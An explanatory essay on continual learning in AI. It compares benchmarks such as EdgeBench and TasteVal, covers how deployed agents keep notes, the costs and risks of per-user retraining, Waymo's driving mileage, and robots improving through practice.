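Remembering the old database and noticing the new one require different behaviour, and no single method seems good at both. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, compares eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B (8 billion weights). Some of the methods change only the text the model sees, while others change its weights.

In one experiment, a model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions after examining its mistakes, raised accuracy on finance by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared after the model moved on to biology. Self-distillation was slower but steadier, and was the only method that left the model at least as good as it started in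 all three subjects.

The methods ranked differently when the subject stayed the same but the facts changed. The researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that had changed and others that had not. A good learner should replace the outdated facts and leave the rest alone. Self-distillation struggled to do this, a problem the researchers call "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning adapted best, but it was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

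The self-distillation result needs careful interpretation because this comparison uses a different teacher from Shenfeld's version, which taught new facts well. In Shenfeld's version, the teacher is given the new information. Here, the teacher is the model as it was before the latest change. It still gives the old facts, so it hinders the student's learning when those facts are wrong.

The researchers also tested agents whose actions changed the web application they were working in, so each step started from the state the previous one had left. Both a playbook and training on examples helped at every sequence length tested, but the agents still succeeded less often as the sequences grew longer.

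### Looking for scores from later models

The models in Continual Learning Bench are old by the standards of late 2026. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.18 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games that later models mastered. An improvement that large could easily carry over to the benchmark's tasks involving databases and bugs. But in late November the official leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, with none from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 families, so it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement those models would achieve.

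In EBR-bench, Epoch AI has models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated adventure board game. Each model plays eight games to learn and then two for a score, and the better of those two counts. Epoch AI reported early on that it saw little sign of learning from experience. Models tested since then include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Their scores alone don't show whether they learned, because a strong player could do just as well in the first game. Epoch AI also measures how much the earlier games affect performance, but since September it has analysed those results internally instead of publishing them as charts.

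*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, covers work that people and AI do together and has levels that an agent must pass in order. It still describes continual learning as a key challenge for agent harnesses.

### Twelve hours on one problem

A test can give an agent one long problem, rather than many short ones in a row, and measure how fast the agent improves. *EdgeBench*, released in July 2026 by Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 problems of this kind. They include scientific data analysis, large software projects, scheduling and routing puzzles, professional documents, formal proofs and games. The recorded effort of human experts averages 57 hours per problem, with a maximum of 320 hours.

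Five models worked on every problem three times, for 12 hours each time. Including some runs that lasted 28 or 72 hours, the study covers roughly 38,000 hours of work. The agent can run its own tests without limit. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or comments. This is roughly how a professional alternates between private drafts and a client's reaction. The judge also grades the work at regular intervals without telling the agent, so the researchers can follow progress between submissions.

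On average, scores rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. After two hours, Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points out of 100, and after twelve hours it had 51.3. GPT-5.5 finished with 48.4, GPT-5.4 with 39.3, and the Chinese open models GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 37.4 and 31.0. All five averages closely followed the same type of curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)ᵇ)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, and S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. At t_mid hours the bracket equals 1 + 1, so the score is half the ceiling. The exponent b controls how sharply the score rises around that point. Opus 4.8's scores roughly fit a ceiling of 56, a t_mid of 0.77 hours and a b of 0.87:

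S(2) = 56 / (1 + (0.77/2)^0.87) = 56 / 1.436 = 39.0

S(12) = 56 / (1 + (0.77/12)^0.87) = 56 / 1.092 = 51.3

The same curve gives a score of 45.2 at four hours, compared with the real score of 45.7. For all five models, the first six and a half hours were enough to predict the rest of the curve to within about a point.

ByteDance's researchers explain the curve's shape by treating each problem as many small pieces, where solving one makes related ones easier. Progress is slow at the start because few pieces have been solved that could help with others, and slow at the end because few remain unsolved. They also assume that each further step in difficulty multiplies how much an agent has to search, which is why the curve depends on the logarithm of time.

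The explanation is plausible, but the close fit is weak evidence for it because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The smoothness comes from averaging 134 problems. In any one run, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly.

In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves from the original detector data. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours and raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of the versions raised it by at least a tenth of a point. For a while the agent tried general improvements that didn't help. The judge scored the parts of the answer separately, so the agent could see that it was losing the most points on the motion of the two colliding objects. It then focused on that and raised the score for that part from 64 to 89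 in an hour.

### Telling learning from luck

The rising curves in EdgeBench don't by themselves show any learning, because they plot the best score so far, which can never fall. More time gives an agent more attempts, which can raise its best score even if it learns nothing. If an agent rolled a die every hour and kept its highest number, its curve would also rise quickly and then flatten.

The researchers tested this on 17 of the problems. For each one, they compared a continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs that each started from nothing. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the restarts scored 36.1. Keeping its experience therefore improved the model's score by 6.9 points, or 19 percent, over repeated fresh attempts with the same total time.

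Some of those 6.9 points may not come from learning either. A restart discards unfinished work as well as lessons, and a program that takes five hours to write can't be finished in two, even if the agent remembers its lessons. A test could separate these effects by deleting the files and keeping the notes, or the reverse. Another experiment suggests that memory itself matters. On 42 problems, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve when its input could hold a million tokens instead of 200,000, even though both versions could save files.

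EdgeBench also claims that agents' learning speed has doubled roughly every three months. It compares models on 18 problems, chosen because the models' first attempts were about equally poor, averaging 6.9 points, and defines learning speed as the number of points a model then gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. That is about three doublings in 221 days, or one every two and a half months. The slower three-month estimate comes from a line through the two leading models at each release date.

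Equal starting scores remove only some of the advantage of knowing more. A newer model may know a better method from its training and just need a few attempts to get it working. The measure counts hours rather than attempts, so a model that works faster can also look like a better learner. The newer GPT models did submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions also improved on their previous best, so more frequent attempts can't be the whole explanation. The trend covers only about seven months and 18 problems, and a score with a maximum of 100 can't keep doubling for long.

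### Choosing which experiments to run

EdgeBench records how long people took but not how their scores improved over that time, so it can't show whether people learn faster than machines. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives people and machines the same tasks and measures how well each chooses experiments in AI research, where one experiment can occupy expensive chips for hours.

TasteVal has eight open-ended research problems. The person or model being tested chooses each experiment and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming, so coding skill gives no advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard. A researcher who reaches the same score with half the experimental computation counts as twice as good.

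This standard depends a good deal on who took part, because as few as two experts worked on a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and they keep the problems private so that later models can't train on them.

Each experiment is a piece of experience, so counting experiments is close to measuring sample efficiency. Both the experts and the models start with prior knowledge of the field. As with ARC-AGI-3, the count leaves out the computation a model uses to think between experiments, so a model could do well and still use more computation overall than a person.

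TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has six language models propose research using only work published up to 2025, then compares their proposals with what people in the same four fields published in 2026. The models matched the general directions well but did far worse on specific approaches. The comparison favours people because it treats what they went on to do as the right answer, so a good idea that nobody had tried by the end of the year would count against the model.

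### Hours instead of months

None of these tests lasts as long as the six months a new video editor may need. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 problems, and Asawa warns that this may be too short to reveal the limits of keeping everything in the model's input. Keeping the full history works well for 40 database questions, but after months of questions it would no longer fit in the input. The agent would then need a way to select what to keep, which the memory systems did badly.

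EdgeBench's longest runs took three days, and extending its curves doesn't show how much an agent would learn in a job over months. The rough curve for Opus 4.8 gives a score of 54.9 after 72 hours and, if extended, only 56.0 after six months, but it describes one fixed problem with a ceiling. In a job the problems keep changing, so the useful measure is whether the tenth project goes better than the first. EdgeBench can't test that because it discards everything when a problem ends. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving an agent a series of machine-learning projects, each with its own round of ideas, experiments and a final choice, and measuring how what the agent kept from earlier projects affects the next.

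An agent can also get far more practice in an hour than a person can. In the gravitational-wave run, GPT-5.5 submitted a new version about every three minutes for half a day, and the judge was always available. A person might need weeks to get that much feedback from a supervisor. The advantage disappears when feedback is slow. An agent that forecasts real furniture sales gets annual results only once a year, however fast it works, so the twelve rounds that Asawa and colleagues simulated would take twelve years.

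## What systems in use show about learning on the job

A coding agent that works out how to run a company's tests will have to work it out again in the next session unless something saves the answer. Products sold in late 2026 mostly save it as text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file called CLAUDE.md from the project's folder at the start of each session. If the user asks the agent to record a correction there, later sessions start with that correction. The code editor Cursor has similar rules files. Some agents also keep skill files, each with instructions for one kind of job, and open them only when that job comes up.

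Chat assistants do much the same. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up information from past chats in a separate database, according to *Transformer*. During a long session, agents such as Codex also replace older parts of the record with a summary.

None of this takes much computing power. If an agent reads 2,000 tokens of notes with a model that uses 49 billion weights for each token, as V4-Pro does, the reading takes

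2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 2,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, a brain does that much computation in a fifth of a second. But an agent's notes stay with one user or project by default, so agents at a thousand companies may each have to discover the same quirk in a popular program.

Lessons reach everyone only when the developer retrains the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, far more often. It applies reinforcement learning to data from users' coding sessions, and has released new weights as often as every five hours. Composer therefore learns from its work, but because every user gets the same update, it can learn what programmers generally want more easily than what one team wants.

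### Why companies seldom retrain a model for each user

One reason is cost. V4-Pro's weights take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so a personal copy would fill ten H100 chips. At October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, keeping that copy ready would cost about $660 a day, whether or not its owner was using it. A shared copy costs less per person because it can serve many people at once.

LoRA avoids most of this cost by training only a small set of added weights. Each set needs only about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Google's Vertex AI platform already lets business customers adapt Gemini models this way. Transformer compares the method to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but couldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

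Deciding what a model should learn from a conversation is harder. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or have given up, and a user who praises an answer may not know that it is wrong. Training on every conversation could damage old skills as easily as it adds new ones. Malicious users could also teach the model to be racist, and according to Transformer, even well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its original training.

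Personal weights would also undermine safety testing. A developer tests a model before release and assumes that customers will get the same model. If a million customers' copies changed every night, customers would be using a million models that the developer had never tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that students of machine learning hear that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin". She said that a model that keeps learning after release could make its earlier safety tests invalid.

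If a developer trains shared weights on one company's documents, the model might reveal them to another company. Separate weights for each customer prevent this, but then no customer benefits from another's experience. A user can also read, correct or delete a written note, but removing one lesson from billions of weights is much harder.

Social media feeds show that companies will accept some of these problems when the product is simple enough. The feeds' algorithms adapt to each user in real time, and Transformer calls them a rough example of continual learning. Lambert expects scaling alone to produce human-like continual learning, but he would rather companies didn't offer it to the public, because he worries about what they would do with such a fast and personal feedback loop.

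### Learning to drive

Driving allows a more direct comparison, because both people and machines do it on public roads. Patel puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, which is about 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour.

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which it equates to over 300 human lifetimes of driving (Waymo, 2026). In March, when the total stood at 170 million, it reported driving over 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). At that rate, the fleet covers the teenager's 600 miles every minute and a half.

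But the driverless miles are a poor measure of how much practice the software needed, because Waymo had already judged it fit to drive alone. A figure from July 2018, when the company was still mainly testing, is more useful. Techyes' *Waymo self driving cars 8 million miles testing*, a copy of a news report from that month, says the cars had driven 8 million miles, and that the company had also driven 5 billion miles in simulation. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* gives a later simulated total of more than 20 billion.

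| Waymo's driving | Miles | Multiple of 600 miles of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Road testing by July 2018 | 8 million | 13,000 |
| Driverless miles through June 2026 | 270 million | 450,000 |
| Simulated miles by July 2018 | 5 billion | 8 million |
| Simulated miles, later figure | 20 billion | 33 million |

These ratios leave out the teenager's first sixteen years. At 14 waking hours a day, that is about 80,000 hours of watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do. Driving eight million miles at 30 miles an hour takes 270,000 hours, only about three times as long. Few of the teenager's 80,000 hours involved roads, so a fair ratio for the road testing must lie between 3 and 13,000. Adding the simulated miles would raise the ratio, but many of those miles probably repeated similar situations.

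The machine also has advantages that mileage doesn't measure. Waymo's sixth-generation car has 13 cameras, four laser scanners and six radars. Engineers spent years designing its software and choosing what it should practise. It drives only within set boundaries, which in Las Vegas enclosed 24 square miles in October 2026, whereas a new driver can try any road in the country.

The two drivers also don't reach the same standard. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. People would therefore have had about 841 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1,026 such crashes, or one every 260,000 miles. A learner who practises for 600 miles is very unlikely to have one, and gets a licence without proving that they can avoid it. However quickly its software learns, Waymo needs millions of miles to show that its cars crash less often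 than people, so some of the mileage demonstrates safety rather than training the software.

Waymo's simulation saved time by running many virtual cars at once. In 2018, more than 25,000 of them covered around 8 million miles a day, about 14 times as many as Waymo's real fleet drove daily in March 2026. Each virtual car averaged only about 320 miles a day, or 13 miles an hour around the clock, which is no faster than a real car in city traffic. Engineers could also make the virtual cars repeat rare situations that would be too dangerous to repeat on a real street.

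### Robots that improve with practice

Cloth bends, slips and bunches up, which makes it harder to simulate than the solid objects that a simulated car mostly meets on a road. Some companies with laundry-folding robots therefore have them practise on real objects.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that turns camera pictures and written instructions into movements. Before it practised anything, the model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. The company's post about the same work, *π∗0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), explains why copying demonstrations isn't enough. If the gripper lands slightly off target, the robot is in a position that the demonstrations didn't cover, so it is likely to make a bigger mistake next, and the errors build up.

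The cause of a failure can also come long before the failure itself. A robot making espresso may pick up the filter holder at a bad angle and only run into trouble when it tries to fit the holder into the machine. To find the actions that helped or hurt, Amin and colleagues train a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for failing. If the prediction falls from 100 steps to 60 over ten steps of movement, the robot has gained

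(100 − 60) − 10 = 30 steps

If it rises from 100 to 120, the result is −30. The model trains on both positive and negative actions, labeled by whether their results pass a threshold. In use, the robot's instructions specify positive actions only.

The robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts without human corrections. Four robots made 300 attempts in total, the researchers retrained the model, and the robots made 300 more. The success rate passed 90 percent after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour had risen by half after the second. An attempt had to finish within 200 seconds to count. If none ran over, the 600 attempts took at most about 33 hours of robot time, or about eight hours with all four robots working at once.

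Harder tasks took more practice and more help. To learn to assemble cardboard boxes, the robots made 960 attempts in each round of practice, and an expert could take control and correct mistakes in 360 of them. Output fell after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second. Practice more than doubled the number of espresso drinks made per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot could then make espresso for 13 hours straight.

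People still had to judge every attempt and set up the next one. Each round of training also started from the original pretrained model and used all the data collected for the task so far, because Amin and colleagues found that this kept the model from drifting. A person learning to fold boxes builds on earlier lessons instead of starting over each time. The robot does improve from experience, but restarting from the original model avoids much of the problem of building on earlier learning.

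*RL Token* (2026) describes a later method from the same company that changes far less of the model. It freezes the large model and trains a small network to adjust the movements the large model proposes. The large model also gives the small network a compact summary of what the cameras show. Because the network is small, a computer on the robot can update it hundreds of times a second. Training reuses each piece of experience several times, so extra computation makes up for scarce practice, as it did in Kim and colleagues' work with text.

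A robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster with 15 minutes of recorded practice. Charts in Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) show that the median insertion time fell from 4.6 seconds (228 control steps) to 1.3 seconds (66 steps). After practice, half of the robot's attempts were quicker than any human demonstration in the training data. But the people giving those demonstrations were controlling the robot remotely, and would surely have been quicker with their own hands. The method also concentrates on the hardest few seconds of a task that a large model can already mostly do.

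### Why physical practice takes so long

The Ethernet training took two hours in total. Resets and other overheads took up all but 15 minutes of that. For practice in the physical world, a rough formula is

elapsed time = attempts × (time per attempt + time to reset) ÷ number of robots

The robots in these experiments made at least 400 attempts at each task. If the cable task took 400, each attempt lasted about 2 seconds, with an average of 16 seconds of overhead. A computer ten times as fast would save almost no time, because the cable still has to move and someone has to unplug it. Nor would a faster computer shorten the time it takes to grind coffee. Physical practice also wears out parts, and a mistake can break something.

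Using more robots helps much more. SOP, a system from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, collects experience from a group of robots, trains one shared model and sends the new weights back to them, usually within seconds or tens of seconds. *SOP* (2026) reports that the time needed to reach a given standard falls almost in proportion to the number of robots. People can't combine their practice this way, so if a hundred new workers each pack boxes for a day, each gains only one day's practice.

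In the largest such experiment, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots learned to package phones, starting from a model already trained on human demonstrations and corrections. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of its camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, then trained the shared model more often on what the successful robots had done. One robot could therefore learn to avoid a mistake from another that had succeeded in a similar situation.

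Success rose from 95 of 120 trials (79.2 percent) to 118 of 120 (98.3 percent). The trials used two robots that had collected none of the training data, so the lessons carried over to other machines. The robots still needed people to mark successes and reset the equipment. A local fault occurred in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3 percent of total robot time.

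| Task | Practice on the robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues | 600 attempts in two rounds | Success above 90%, 50% more items an hour |
| One shirt with the collar facing up, Amin and colleagues | 1,200 attempts in two rounds | 97% success in a test where the earlier model often failed |
| Cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues | 1,920 attempts in two rounds | Twice as many boxes an hour |
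| Ethernet cable, *RL Token* | 15 minutes of robot data | Median time cut from 4.6 to 1.3 seconds |
| Packaging phones, *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Fleet of 96 robots | Success up from 79.2% to 98.3% |

Pooling experience saves time but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of experience needed. In the phone experiment, each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the fleet's size, so a bigger fleet gathered more data. Its better results don't show that the method learns more from each attempt.

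Spreading practice across more robots also has a limit. If 10,000 robots each made one attempt before any training, they would all make beginners' mistakes. To learn from the mistakes a better robot makes, the fleet has to improve first and then try again. The robots assembling boxes needed a second round for this reason, and adding robots would not have let them do both rounds at once.

Learning on the job is also limited by how long results take to arrive. A thousand copies of an agent, each forecasting sales for a different furniture shop, would learn a lot in a year about how shops differ, but they would have seen only one Christmas and one year of the economy.

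### How much the gap matters

Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and doesn't expect developers to solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on the podcast. Their argument is based on knowledge that a worker can gain only on the job, such as what a particular boss likes.

Others think the problem is smaller than it looks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, guessed that a solution was three to five big papers away.

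Douglas's prediction had not clearly come true by early December. Models had become much better at working out unfamiliar games, and fleets of robots were learning from their own attempts, but the models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work still fell short of its standard for employees. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, has a stricter standard. He thinks a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from experience, work out what problem it is trying to solve and add what it learns without overwriting what it already knows. In the robot experiments, people chose the task and defined success, so the robots did not have to work out the problem themselves.

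A third view, held by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is that models stuck at roughly the level of early 2026, with no continual learning, would still transform society. The strongest example since then of what AI can do without continual learning is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

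The proof makes it hard to argue that a machine must learn as people do before it can produce important new ideas, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs. Mathematicians publish most of what they know, so a model can learn it in training, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof without a customer's feedback. A video editor may be able to learn the most useful things only from the boss's reactions. The result also doesn't show that learning during the project was unimportant, since a long attempt at one problem gives a model many chances to learn from failed ideas kept in its context or in notes.

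For most work, the practical question is how far a model's better start can make up for its slower improvement. Suppose a new editor gets 40 percent of cuts right at first and gains 5 percentage points a month, while a model gets 70 percent right and learns nothing from the job. The editor catches up after six months, or after ten if the developer's new versions add 2 points a month. If people usually leave the job within six months, the model would be better throughout, but if they stay for ten years, it would be worse for most of that time.
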